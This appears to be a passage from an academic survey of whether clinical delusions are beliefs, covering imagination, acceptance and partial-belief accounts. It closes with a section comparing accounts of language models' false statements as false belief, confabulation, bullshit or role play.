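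Levy gives reasons to think the change is common. People who claim to channel spirits or aliens may begin by pretending to. They write manuals advising beginners to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves. Another example is Paul Ingram, whose daughters accused him of abuse after "recovering" memories of it. He denied it at first, but his pastor encouraged him to imagine the events as a way of recovering the memories. He came to "remember" them and confessed, even to bizarre crimes involving Satanic ceremonies. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Levy finds it hard to identify any difference between Ingram's state and an ordinary belief.

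Philip Gerrans, who holds a view related to Currie's, tries to explain why patients neither believe their delusions nor reject them. He thinks that delusions come from the brain's default network, which produces spontaneous thoughts about ourselves and our lives. A thought becomes a belief only when another system, in the prefrontal cortex, has tested whether it is consistent with everything else. A delusion captures so much of the patient's attention that this testing never properly happens. Levy objects that this account makes patients more rational than healthy people in one respect, since healthy people easily come to believe what they imagine. That would be surprising but not impossible.

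Another objection is that we can usually control what we imagine. The reader of the novel can imagine London under the sea, imagine it on fire instead, or think about something else. DS could not simply stop thinking that his father was an impostor. Currie can answer that many imaginings are involuntary in the ordinary sense. Noordhof gives the example of someone who comes home late at night and suddenly imagines, without trying to, a man lurking nearby. And a patient who doesn't realise that he is producing a thought will find it hard to stop. This reply seems good as far as it goes, but an imagining like Noordhof's is usually soon forgotten, whereas DS's delusion had lasted two years.

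Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, who defend doxasticism, ask why a patient would mistake only one of his imaginings for a belief. If his self-monitoring has failed, we might expect him to mistake his daydreams for beliefs too. Currie's best answer is probably that a strange experience prompts the delusional thought and seems to confirm it each time the experience recurs, whereas daydreams have no such support. But Noordhof replies that if the patient takes the thought to be based on experience, and doesn't see that he has added anything to it, he is very close to having a badly grounded belief about his wife. It is unclear why his mistake would be limited to a belief about himself.

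Finally, some patients do act on their delusions. López-Silva and colleagues mention one who was convinced he had a second head, tried to remove it with an axe and later shot at it. They also cite Young and Leafhead, who found that all the Cotard patients they discussed behaved in some way that fitted the delusion.

Currie could say that these patients have passed from imagining to believing. Gerrans prefers to say that imagination leads to action much more often than we think. A parent whose teenager is late home may phone the child's friends, pace about and drive around the suburb. Gerrans thinks she is trying to relieve her anxiety by acting out what she imagines, and doesn't believe that her child is in hospital or has been kidnapped.

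The example isn't quite convincing, because the parent presumably does believe that something *might* have happened, which is reason enough to start phoning. Currie's theory is also attractive because imaginings do not have the effects of beliefs, which explains why so many patients fail to act. If imaginings can have all those effects, the theory no longer explains this. The mixture of action and inaction led Andy Egan to propose a state halfway between belief and imagination.

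### Frankish on acceptance

Frankish thinks the word "belief" covers two different things. When a man steps over a loose stair without thinking about it, we say he believes it is loose. Frankish calls this a *level 1* belief, which is a disposition to behave in certain ways. It need not be conscious, and it comes in degrees, since the man may be more or less confident that the stair is loose. People form a *level 2* belief when they make up their minds. They commit themselves to a policy of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning and decisions. A person either has such a policy or doesn't, although she may be more or less attached to it.

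Philosophers call a policy of this kind an *acceptance*, and not every acceptance is a belief. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. She uses this claim as a premise when she plans and argues the case, but at home she may think that he did it. Her reason for accepting the claim is professional, and nobody would expect her to abandon it as soon as the evidence looked bad. An acceptance counts as a belief only if it applies in all settings and the person adopted it because she was trying to find the truth.

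Acceptance differs from imagination because people act on what they accept, as the lawyer does in filing the papers. Acceptance may therefore suit patients who act on their delusions some of the time. According to Frankish, a Capgras patient could have a policy of treating his wife as an impostor but also strongly want to stay in his home and avoid a break with his family. He will then act on the policy until it threatens those things, so he may call the police but won't move out. Some accounts of language models compare them to a speaker playing a role, which is roughly acceptance in this sense.

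Frankish made his suggestion about delusions in a comment on Bortolotti's book, and much of that comment supports her. He thinks that rationality is a strong condition on level 1 beliefs but a weak one on level 2 beliefs, because people who sincerely state something they understand have normally shown that they are committed to it. Delusions seem to be level 2 states, at least when they begin, so their irrationality does not show that they aren't beliefs.

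But Frankish also raised the possibility that some delusions are acceptances of the lawyer's kind. Patients may adopt them to meet an emotional or other psychological need rather than because the claims seem probable. We could not then fault a delusion for failing to meet the standards of belief, since it was never an attempt to meet them, though it might still be a bad policy. He offered this as an alternative to Bortolotti's view and thought that each might be true of different patients.

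Bortolotti answered that the two levels are partly arbitrary groupings. People can be aware of some of their dispositions, and they may never have deliberated about some of the things they accept. Frankish himself allows that a policy can turn into a level 1 belief over time. Because there is so much movement between the levels, she doubts that the distinction explains much. She grants that many delusions are more like acceptances than like dispositions, but she doesn't think this counts for or against doxasticism.

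She is right that the boundary between the levels is not sharp, but her answer doesn't address Frankish's question about motives. If a patient says he is dead because the claim meets some need, and not because it seems true to him, that would count against doxasticism. This would be very hard to establish, because Frankish accepts that an irrational belief and a pragmatic acceptance could have exactly the same effects, and that the motive distinguishing them is usually unconscious. Neither watching the patient nor asking him would settle the matter.

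Noordhof's objection to Davidson also applies here. The theory fits stroke patients who deny their paralysis better than it fits people who say they are dead. Frankish suggests looking into the patient's motivation, which is reasonable for a therapist to do but does not yet explain the delusion.

Noordhof also thinks the theory makes ordinary actions harder to understand. When a patient calls the police about an impostor, the obvious explanation is that he thinks there is an impostor. On Frankish's account, he calls because he is confident, usually without being conscious of it, that reasoning from this premise will turn out well.

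Richard Dub has tried to supply the missing motive. He thinks that the patient has a *cognitive feeling*, here that his wife is unfamiliar, and treats it as evidence. The patient accepts that she is an impostor and keeps accepting it because the feeling persists. Dub compares the result to a temporary, simulated belief, which is useful because it lets you respond to something alarming at once, without first revising everything else you think.

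This is an improvement, since feelings do make people cling to ideas, and the view doesn't require the patient to want his wife to be an impostor. But a feeling of unfamiliarity would also support the much weaker claim that she seems strange today. Noordhof suspects that the patient goes beyond this because he takes the stronger claim to be true, in which case he believes it. Elaborated delusions are also a problem, because a simulated belief should not change the patient's other beliefs. Dub also holds that someone who comes to believe his delusion fully is no longer deluded, which is odd, since most people would say that his delusion had got worse.

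Noordhof suggests a version that avoids some of these problems. A patient may trust his family and his own eyes, and feel how badly the delusion conflicts with both. He doesn't take the delusion to be true, but he can't get it out of his view of the world. Some patients are probably in this condition, particularly those whose conviction comes and goes. Noordhof concludes that non-doxasticism is strongest when it is used to draw attention to such variety. He thinks that none of its existing versions succeeds as a general theory, and that doxasticists have the stronger case for now.

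### Berrios on empty speech

Berrios calls delusional reports "empty speech acts". A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or giving an order. On his view, a patient who says that he is dead seems to assert something but doesn't. Berrios thinks the apparent subject of the delusion is only a fragment of information that happened to be present when the delusion formed. A line of nonsense verse might be the nearest comparison. Nobody can believe Lewis Carroll's "All mimsy were the borogoves", because it makes no claim that could be true or false.

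If delusions were empty speech, that would explain their peculiarities. Evidence could not count against them, and nothing would follow from them that patients could think through or act on. We would also not have to work out what someone could mean by saying that he is dead.

However, a delusion can have content even if it is not a belief. Imaginings and acceptances both have content, although people do not revise them in response to evidence or act on them in every setting. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* traces the idea of empty speech to outdated philosophical accounts of belief. Patients' strange behaviour will seem to suggest that their statements express nothing if one assumes, unnecessarily, that a sincere statement must express either a belief that responds to evidence and guides action or nothing at all.

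Patients also give every sign of understanding their own words. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes a young woman with the Cotard delusion who acknowledged that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she did both, but still held that she was dead. Her position was badly inconsistent, but she could not have granted those points without knowing what "dead" means. Other Cotard patients explain that they can move and talk because they are already in heaven. A patient with the Capgras delusion decapitated his stepfather to look for the batteries in his head. He had evidently inferred from his delusion that batteries would be there, which he could not have done if it were a meaningless string of words.

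The patients' feelings are also evidence against Berrios's view. LU was in tears about whether the hospital was heaven, which would be hard to explain if her words had no meaning for her. Berrios may be right about some patients, such as one who repeats a phrase but cannot say what it means or what follows from it. But as a general account of delusions, his view is the least plausible of the three.

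Louis Sass holds the milder view that delusional statements have content but are not literally true or false reports about the world. They may, for example, convey how the patient's experience has changed. López-Silva and colleagues observe that this is compatible with doxasticism, because a patient can have a strange experience and also believe what it seems to show.

### Religious and superstitious attitudes

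Bortolotti's comparison with ordinary irrationality assumes that superstitions and prejudices are beliefs. Tumulty (2012) is inclined to say that neither these nor delusions are beliefs. Tumulty argues that this view fits the psychological evidence equally well, since the evidence shows how often the things we call beliefs break the norms of rationality, and that it gives those norms more weight.

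Neil Van Leeuwen reaches a similar conclusion about much of religion. He distinguishes factual beliefs from what he calls religious credences. A churchgoer who believes that the church roof leaks will rely on that belief whatever he is doing, and will change his mind if he inspects the roof and finds it dry. His attitude to a miracle may matter a great deal during a service but hardly at all when he is deciding whether to see a doctor, and he may not expect evidence to bear on it. Van Leeuwen thinks this attitude is closer to make-believe than to belief, although it can be sincere and very important to the person. Anna Ichino similarly classes superstitions as imaginings.

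Some religious people treat keeping their faith against the evidence as a virtue, even as a moral duty. Frankish suggests that their faith may be an acceptance rather than a belief, and that it could be the closest thing to a delusion in a healthy mind. He doesn't think it is a delusion, because a culture supports it and it is usually harmless.

Extending non-doxasticism in this way answers Bortolotti's charge of a double standard but creates other problems. Gerrans applies it very widely, to religious and social behaviour and even to university administrators who imagine that they are competent. He says he would be happy with a very restricted notion of belief, on which we believe only what we can test in a detached way against everything else. Levy thinks it is hopeless to match the ordinary word "belief" to this kind of testing. He thinks it would be better to give up everyday talk of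 belief altogether, but he isn't ready to do that.

Some delusions also seem unlike religious attitudes in the relevant way. Van Leeuwen's churchgoer can leave the service and return to relying on his factual beliefs. The man who lives calmly with a supposed impostor may be doing something similar when he stops talking to his doctor. But someone who has moved house several times to escape spies relies on the delusion in every setting, much as the churchgoer relies on his belief about the roof.

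## The view that delusions are only partly beliefs

Some patients act as if they believe their delusions, such as someone who keeps moving house to escape spies. Others mostly don't, such as a man who lives contentedly with someone he says is an impostor. Many are somewhere in between. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that some of these patients neither quite believe their delusions nor quite fail to believe them. If he is right, doxasticists and non-doxasticists are both wrong to give a definite answer about whether these patients believe their delusions.

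### Belief as a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's *Mad Belief?* (2011) starts with an imaginary woman, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She acquired this belief by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. If you ask her, she says that most pearls are black, and she wouldn't suggest a pearl necklace to a friend who wanted white jewellery. The supposed belief only makes her flush on the left side of her body when she talks on the telephone, and say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty.

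Schwitzgebel expects us to agree that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white, because her state has none of the effects of a belief, and it is hard not to agree. Miyazono thinks a state can fail to work as a belief and still be one, as a stopped heart is still a heart, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks it has to work as a belief in the person who has it. He doesn't mind that a sunset caused Daiyu's state, since he thinks a belief can arise "in any old weird way". Because he sets no conditions on causes, one can also apply his account to robots and language models.

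The effects he has in mind are *dispositions*, which are tendencies to do or undergo something in certain circumstances, as dogs tend to wag their tails when excited. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, explains the three main kinds. If you believe that there is beer in your fridge, you tend to say so, and to go to the fridge when you want a beer (*behavioural* dispositions). You would be surprised to open it and find none (a *phenomenal* disposition, which concerns conscious experience). You also tend to draw conclusions, such as that you needn't go to the shop (a *cognitive* disposition). Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster the belief's *dispositional stereotype*. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

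How closely a state must resemble belief to count as one depends on why we are asking. A child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. For other purposes this would be misleading, because she wouldn't conclude that Europeans had landed there.

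Schwitzgebel compares "believes" with "tall". If a man is five foot eleven, it may be neither quite right nor quite wrong to call him tall, so we should just give his height. Similarly, when someone matches only part of the stereotype for a belief, we should say which part. Matching only part of it is different from being unsure. Schwitzgebel describes a teacher who usually defines a prime number as any positive integer that divides evenly only by itself and 1. By that definition 1 is a prime, but if you asked her, she would promptly say that it isn't. She is confident both times, so it would be wrong to say that she is 70 per cent sure of her definition.

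### One Capgras patient

Noordhof mentions a man with the Capgras delusion whose case Lucchelli and Spinnler published in 2007. He thought an impostor had replaced his wife. The table compares what he did with what we would expect of someone who believed this.

| Kind | Expected disposition | Present? | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | To say that his wife is missing | Yes | He wanted to report her disappearance |
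| Behavioural | To look for her | Yes | He once left the house to search for her |
| Behavioural | To keep the impostor at a distance | No | He spoke to her very gently |
| Phenomenal | To feel uneasy with the impostor | No | He seemed pleased to see her |
| Cognitive | To wonder what she knows of his past with his wife | Probably | He had an inquiring manner when they talked about it |
| Cognitive | To suspect her of a part in the disappearance | Apparently not | He urged her to come to the police station with him |

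We can't just count the rows, because we could easily add more, and some matter more than others. Schwitzgebel leaves us to judge how much weight each one deserves. This man seems closer to believing than to not believing, since he might simply have been too kind to blame a stranger for being there. A man who flirts with the supposed impostor and never looks for his wife is further from believing, since he would match little more than the first row. Patients who attack the supposed impostor might match almost all the rows. So on this account we can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether a patient believes the delusion. Schwitzgebel adds that the possibility of partial belief does not show that any particular delusion is a partial belief.

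Patients usually assert their delusions when they try to say what they really think, but Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet suggests that sincere assertion isn't enough for full belief. Juliet, an imaginary woman with no delusions, says without any doubt that all races are equally intelligent. But she tends to be surprised when a black person says something smart, and most of her spontaneous reactions fit the opposite view. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is somewhere between believing what she says and not believing it. Beliefs matter to us because they shape how people act, react and think in general, and what people say is only one part of that.

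Someone who accepts Gendler's aliefs could say instead that Juliet fully believes in equality but has automatic reactions that conflict with that belief. The man in the table might likewise believe that his wife is missing and be automatically pleased by a familiar face. This is a good alternative for brief reactions, but it is less convincing for a patient who goes on living happily with the supposed impostor for months, because that takes much deliberate action.

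### Egan on bimagination

Schwitzgebel describes a patient's dispositions without saying what kind of mental state lies behind them. Andy Egan proposes a state he calls *bimagination*, which has some features of belief and some of imagination. He thinks a delusion resembles an imagining in being only weakly connected to evidence, inference and action. But patients assert their delusions as true and sometimes act on them, as they would with a belief.

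Egan's theory improves on Currie's in one way. Currie's patient has an ordinary imagining and is wrong about what it is, whereas Egan's patient doesn't have to make that mistake. The blog post *bimagining, pimagining* (2016) considers this an advantage because it places the confusion in the state itself, not in how the person identifies it. Even on Egan's theory, though, a patient who insists that he fully believes his delusion would be overstating how much he believes it.

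The post also gives a reason to doubt that the mixture makes sense: imagining something is by its nature opposed to taking it to be real. The reader who imagines London under the sea does so partly by setting aside what she knows about London. If that is right, belief and imagination can't simply be blended.

Bortolotti helpfully distinguishes two things that "partly a belief" could mean. It could mean that a woman has a belief with no definite content, or that she half-believes and half-imagines something definite, such as that the nurses are poisoning her. Egan holds the second view. Schwitzgebel's view seems to be neither, since he thinks it can be indefinite whether someone believes a claim even when the claim itself is clear. The man in the table, for example, made a clear claim, that his wife had disappeared.

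Noordhof grants that mixed states fit patients better than familiar states do, but objects that it is unclear what they explain. If you learn that a man believes his wife is missing, you expect him to look for her, but not if he only imagines it. If he bimagines it, it is hard to know what to expect. Egan could specify which features of belief the state has and which of imagination. But people with the Capgras delusion behave in ways that range from flirtatious to violent, so he might need a different mixture for almost every patient, and would then be listing their dispositions, as Schwitzgebel does.

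### Hohwy and Rajan on illusions

Another proposal places delusions between belief and perception. In *Delusions as Forensically Disturbing Perceptual Inferences*, Hohwy and Rajan (2011) compare delusions with illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you measure them. Delusions similarly survive most attempts to test them. Both can also have limited effects on a person's other beliefs and behaviour. People who enjoy a ventriloquist's act don't conclude that dolls can talk, and some patients with mirrored-self misidentification merely avoid mirrors.

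The comparison may explain why DS accepted his parents on the telephone but not in person. In the ventriloquist illusion, what we see makes the voice seem to come from the doll, and the effect disappears when we hear the voice alone. Perhaps the strange feeling DS had when he saw his parents similarly kept their voices from reassuring him. Hohwy and Rajan admit that this is only a suggestion based on one patient.

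An obvious difference is that people who measure the lines accept that they are equal, whereas DS did not accept that the man was his father. Hohwy and Rajan reply that we act on many illusions without noticing them, as when voices on television seem to come from the people on the screen. They also deny that perception and belief are fundamentally different. On the theory they favour, the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce its errors by revising its picture of the world or by acting on the world. It does this over milliseconds in early perception and over much longer periods in what we call belief. Perceptions, like beliefs, could therefore be irrational. If the faulty process left a patient torn between "this is an impostor" and "it can't be an impostor", he might act inconsistently. *Delusions, illusions, and inference under uncertainty* (Hohwy, 2013) develops the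 theory further by examining how people differ in the uncertainty they expect.

Hohwy and Rajan try to explain how delusions arise, which Schwitzgebel and Egan do not. But their theory isn't much of a threat to doxasticism. If perception and belief are products of the same process, a delusion can still be a belief in some sense, as Hohwy and Rajan allow. Bortolotti adds that delusions are not as fixed as illusions. Nobody has been able to reason away the Müller-Lyer illusion, but she quotes a woman who designed a "four-step system" to question her paranoid beliefs and replace them.

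### Whether the role is missing or blocked

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bortolotti and, in a 2013 paper, Bayne and Hattiangadi argue against Schwitzgebel that delusions play the role of beliefs in explaining and predicting intentional actions. The man in the table wanted to go to the police, and the natural explanation is that he believed his wife was missing. Saying that he matched part of a stereotype would be much less informative. Bortolotti finds Schwitzgebel's approach plausible and prefers it to any doxasticism with a strict standard for belief. But most patients meet her own modest standard, so she sees no advantage in talk of partial beliefs.

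This is a good reply for most persecutory delusions. For the others, Schwitzgebel can say that we should judge an explanation by everything it leads us to expect. Saying that the man fully believed his wife was missing explains his trip to the police, but not why he was pleased to see the impostor. If he had flirted with her and never searched, nearly all our predictions would have been wrong. Schwitzgebel also points out that Bortolotti treats endorsement as necessary for belief, yet writes near the end of her book that endorsement comes in degrees. He thinks she should therefore accept that many delusions are in-between cases, but she accepts this only for the badly endorsed ones.

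Noordhof thinks that Schwitzgebel overlooks the difference between a state that lacks part of the role of a belief and a state that something prevents from playing that role. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when you drop it. A patient's excusing conditions might likewise prevent a delusion from playing the role of a belief, even though it is still a belief.

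Schwitzgebel invites this objection by writing that the state has to "actually play" its role. But his account is about dispositions, and the packed glass is still disposed to break. He can accept Noordhof's distinction and ask whether a particular patient's disposition is blocked or absent. Tumulty put a similar question to Bayne and Pacherie, who had used Schwitzgebel's account to defend doxasticism. In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, she argues that the account does not show that delusions are beliefs. As Porcher reports, she accepts some of the excuses. A patient may not act on his delusion because he knows that doing so could put him in hospital. He is still disposed to act, but fear stops him. A patient with little motivation to do anything, however, may have no such disposition.

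Bayne and Pacherie also deny that emotions are part of the stereotype, so a Capgras patient's lack of concern for his wife would not count against belief. Tumulty replies that removing emotions could weaken the case that the patient has the belief. Someone who lacks one of five dispositions can still match the other four, but someone who lacks one of three can match only two, and people with delusions are not reliably better at matching those.

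Noordhof gives the best answer to his own objection when he disputes Flores's claim that people with delusions keep the capacity to respond to evidence. He compares them to someone with a sports injury whose pain forces her to stop before finishing a two-mile run. It would be odd to say she can currently run two miles. He argues that if lasting features of a person reliably stop her from doing something, they count against her having the capacity. The same reasoning should apply to dispositions. If brain damage or emotional flatness always stops a man from looking for his wife, he isn't disposed to look for her.

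Noordhof could answer that some obstacles lie outside the patient. A man might search for his wife if his family stopped assuring him that she was in the next room. Some patients may well be like this, and they would then have the disposition to search. But where all the obstacles come from the patient's own lasting condition, Schwitzgebel seems to have the better argument.

### Belief in clinics and courts

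Porcher concludes more generally that the everyday concept of belief can't adequately describe such patients. It works well when what people say, do, feel and infer is consistent, but our ordinary use of the word doesn't settle which of these should take priority when they conflict. He thinks further observation would not reveal whether the patient *really* believes the delusion, because there is no such fact to find. He recommends that researchers study the cognitive and neurological processes behind a delusion instead. Bayne came close to agreeing in 2010, when he wrote that our ordinary conception of belief may not be definite enough to settle whether many belief-like states are beliefs.

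This seems right about the hardest cases, although psychologists can also study how people apply the word "belief" to them. But a vague word can still have clear cases. Some people are plainly tall, and a person who gives up a job and leaves town to escape persecutors plainly believes in them.

It may also cause practical problems to stop asking whether patients believe their delusions, yes or no. Bortolotti notes that views on this question affect decisions about patients' treatment, responsibility and rights. She allows that someone with partial beliefs might be only partially autonomous, but this is awkward for a doctor who has to decide whether a patient may refuse medicine. Bayne and Pacherie point out that cognitive behavioural therapy treats patients as believers, by gently inviting them to question how plausible and consistent their delusions are. A therapist who gave up the yes or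 no question could still do this, though she might have less reason to expect it to help. She would also have to find out what each patient does, because a woman who says that the nurses are poisoning her but eats their food needs different help from one who has stopped eating.

Whether someone fully believes a delusion can affect how much a court blames him. *The Ethics of Delusional Belief* gives the example of George, who attacks his neighbours because of a delusion that they are trying to kill him. He may not be fully to blame, presumably in part because he thinks he is in danger. If he only partly believes it, this excuse looks weaker. Schwitzgebel replies to Bortolotti that these questions are complicated, and that a philosophical view that makes them simple is misleading. This is fair, but it doesn't help a jury reach a verdict. It might help more to say that the jury needs to know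 how George saw his neighbours when he attacked them, not whether he believed the delusion in general. A man who is an in-between case over the course of a year could still be as frightened as a full believer at the time of the attack.

Even if a defendant definitely believed his delusion, that would not be enough to excuse him. The blog post *delusions and responsibility for action* (2017) discusses Jeremiah Wright, who killed his seven-year-old son in 2011. It asks whether having a delusion can settle legal accountability when so many ordinary beliefs also resist evidence. Hohwy and Rajan think that people are readiest to call a state a delusion, whatever kind of state it is, when it impairs someone's decision-making, autonomy and responsibility. The conviction that aliens have abducted you may be as strange as many delusions, but it often has few such consequences, so psychiatrists don't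 treat it. If Hohwy and Rajan are right, doctors and courts already depend on judgments about impairment, and would lose less than Bortolotti fears by leaving open whether delusions are beliefs.

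## Rival accounts of false statements by language models

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a minor novelist was born in Leeds, when she was born in Bristol. The user objects, but the chatbot insists on Leeds and mentions a plaque on the house. If a person did this, we would say that the person was lying or had a false belief. Writers on language models have offered several other descriptions, and they disagree partly because, like philosophers of delusion, they have different requirements for what counts as a belief.

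### False belief

If the chatbot has a false belief about the novelist, something inside the model must represent the world, since a state that represents nothing can't misrepresent it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) review the main theories of what makes a state represent something. On informational theories, roughly, a state represents what it carries information about, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature. On structural theories, the relations among the states must mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map do. Drawing on research into the internal workings of language models, they argue that the models meet key conditions of each theory they consider. In one well-known study of this kind, computer scientists read the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a model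 playing the game.

Belief involves being disposed to act as well as representing the world, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They find some evidence of such dispositions, particularly in game-like settings, but judge the evidence as a whole inconclusive. It is therefore reasonable to look for false beliefs in models, but not to assume that every false statement expresses one.

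Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain what to look for. They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy*: on subjects where we would expect the model to know the facts, most of what it represents as true is true.
2. *Coherence*: if it represents "Paris is in France" as true, it represents "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim makes no difference.
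3. *Uniformity*: it represents truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
4. *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Researchers look for such states with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein use the failures of earlier probes to show that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify such a state. Two computer scientists had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently found something that coincides with truth only in simple sentences. Coherence alone is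 not enough because properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe.

There is also weak evidence that current models fail the uniformity condition, since the internal pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If they shift the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper instead of an umbrella out in the rain, it was probably relying on that representation.

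On this account, the chatbot falsely believes that the novelist was born in Leeds if it represents that claim as true, in the way it represents ordinary facts, and relies on it in its replies. If it represents the claim as false, or doesn't represent it either way, we need another description of the error. This is a considerable advantage of the account, because researchers could check whether a model has a false belief. The accuracy condition also means that a model can have false beliefs only if it has plenty of true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this resembles Davidson's principle of charity.

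Schwitzgebel looks for belief in a different place. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he applies his dispositional account to machines, whose inner workings don't matter on his view. But some of the dispositions concern conscious experience, so a model without any could be at best an in-between believer. He introduces the term *belief\** for the part that doesn't require consciousness. A model believes\* a claim if it does the following:

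- It consistently affirms the claim when asked.
- It often brings the claim in where it is relevant.
- It rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it.
- It draws the obvious conclusions from it.
- It goes on doing all this unless it meets contrary evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models generally failed this test. He asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Anthropic has since replaced that model. Even in 2025, Schwitzgebel thought models probably did believe\* that Paris is the capital of France. The chatbot has a false belief\* about the novelist's birthplace if it says Leeds in every conversation and infers that she grew up in the north of England, but it has no belief\* about her birthplace if it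 names a different town each time someone asks.

### Confabulation

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer to say that models "confabulate" rather than "hallucinate". "Confabulate" doesn't imply that a model perceives anything, and healthy people also fill gaps in their memories with invented details. The paper defines confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a consistent story, even when there isn't enough of it. Sui and colleagues think this impulse can be valuable, because people use stories to make sense of the world.

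If they are right, false replies should read more like stories than true replies do. To test this, they trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or not, then used it to score how story-like the replies in three collections of dialogues were, from 0 to 1. False replies scored higher on average in all three. The gap was widest in the FaithDial collection, at 0.620 for false replies against 0.518 for true ones, but people wrote those replies, not a model. The "true" group there also included generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to read like stories. In a smaller collection that mixed human replies with those of older models, false replies scored 0.658 and true ones 0.561.

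Only the third collection used replies from ChatGPT. There the average scores were 0.655 for false replies and 0.638 for true ones, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the 75th percentile was slightly higher for true replies. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but this explained almost none of the variation in coherence. So there is little evidence here that modern chatbots tell stories when they get things wrong.

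"Confabulation" might still be a good word for other reasons. An amnesic patient who describes a day at the office is filling a gap, and so, in a way, is a model that supplies a birthplace it has little information about. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare some model hallucinations to the errors healthy people make in a memory experiment. Participants study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later confidently misremember "sleep" as being on it.

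But those participants believe that they saw the word, and the patient presumably believes that he went to the office. If we mean that the model believes its statement too, this account reduces to the first. If we don't, "confabulation" describes how the statement came about but not the model's attitude to it. The clinical requirement that there be no intention to deceive doesn't help much either. It distinguishes a patient from a liar, but it is disputed whether a model can intend anything.

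### Bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" because both imply that something has gone wrong when a model produces a false statement. The model follows the same procedure whether its statement is true or false.

Hicks and colleagues take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student padding out an essay about a book he hasn't read cares only that his sentences sound right. Hicks and colleagues call this *soft* bullshit. In *hard* bullshit, the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. Whether it also produces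 hard bullshit depends on whether we can attribute intentions to it.

On this account, language models' false statements least resemble delusions. LU, who was in tears over whether she was in heaven, cared very much about the truth of what she was saying.

The weak step is the inference from what a model is for to how it works. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for knowing the truth, yet people keep track of the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because that helps it predict text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that, because a model's initial training rewarded prediction, the model only predicts tokens. They add that developers later train models for other things, including honesty.

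Whether a model is indifferent to the truth depends on its internal workings, and this may vary from one statement to the next. "Bullshit" seems a fair description when a model has almost no information about a novelist and gives a home town anyway. The description is much less convincing when the model says that Paris is in France, particularly if it represents this as true and relies on that representation when it answers.

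### Playing a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. The model has learned from a vast number of stories and conversations, and it continues the current conversation as that character would. We can then say that the character thinks the novelist was born in Leeds without saying that the model thinks so, just as we can say that Hamlet suspects his uncle without saying that the actor does.

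The model need not be committed to a single version of the character. In a game of twenty questions, a person normally chooses an object at the start and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may not have chosen anything. If you regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish several ways in which a chatbot can say something false. It may make something up, play a character who deceives people, or say something false in good faith, so to speak, because its training text is out of date. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the World Cup in December 2022 might say that France are the football world champions. One can often tell such a case from an invention by asking again, because a model with old information will keep saying France, while one that is making things up may give a new answer each time.

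The role-play account resembles both Frankish's suggestion that some patients accept a claim as a policy and Currie's account of delusions as imaginings. But Currie's patient mistakes his imagining for a belief, which requires him to have beliefs about himself. An actor or a lawyer can also stop playing a part and say what she really thinks, whereas a chatbot asked to do this may just start playing a franker character.

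In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects that role play normally requires somebody to play the role. The actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs of his own, and if nothing corresponds to him in a chatbot, the comparison is incomplete. Shevlin also doubts that users can keep treating chatbots as fictional characters when companies design them to seem like people with minds. He prefers to attribute beliefs to models to a limited degree. Shanahan and colleagues can answer that they only meant to warn people against crediting the model with everything its character seems to think. The warning is useful, but on that reading their account leaves open whether the model itself has beliefs, and what they are.

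### Avoiding mental terms

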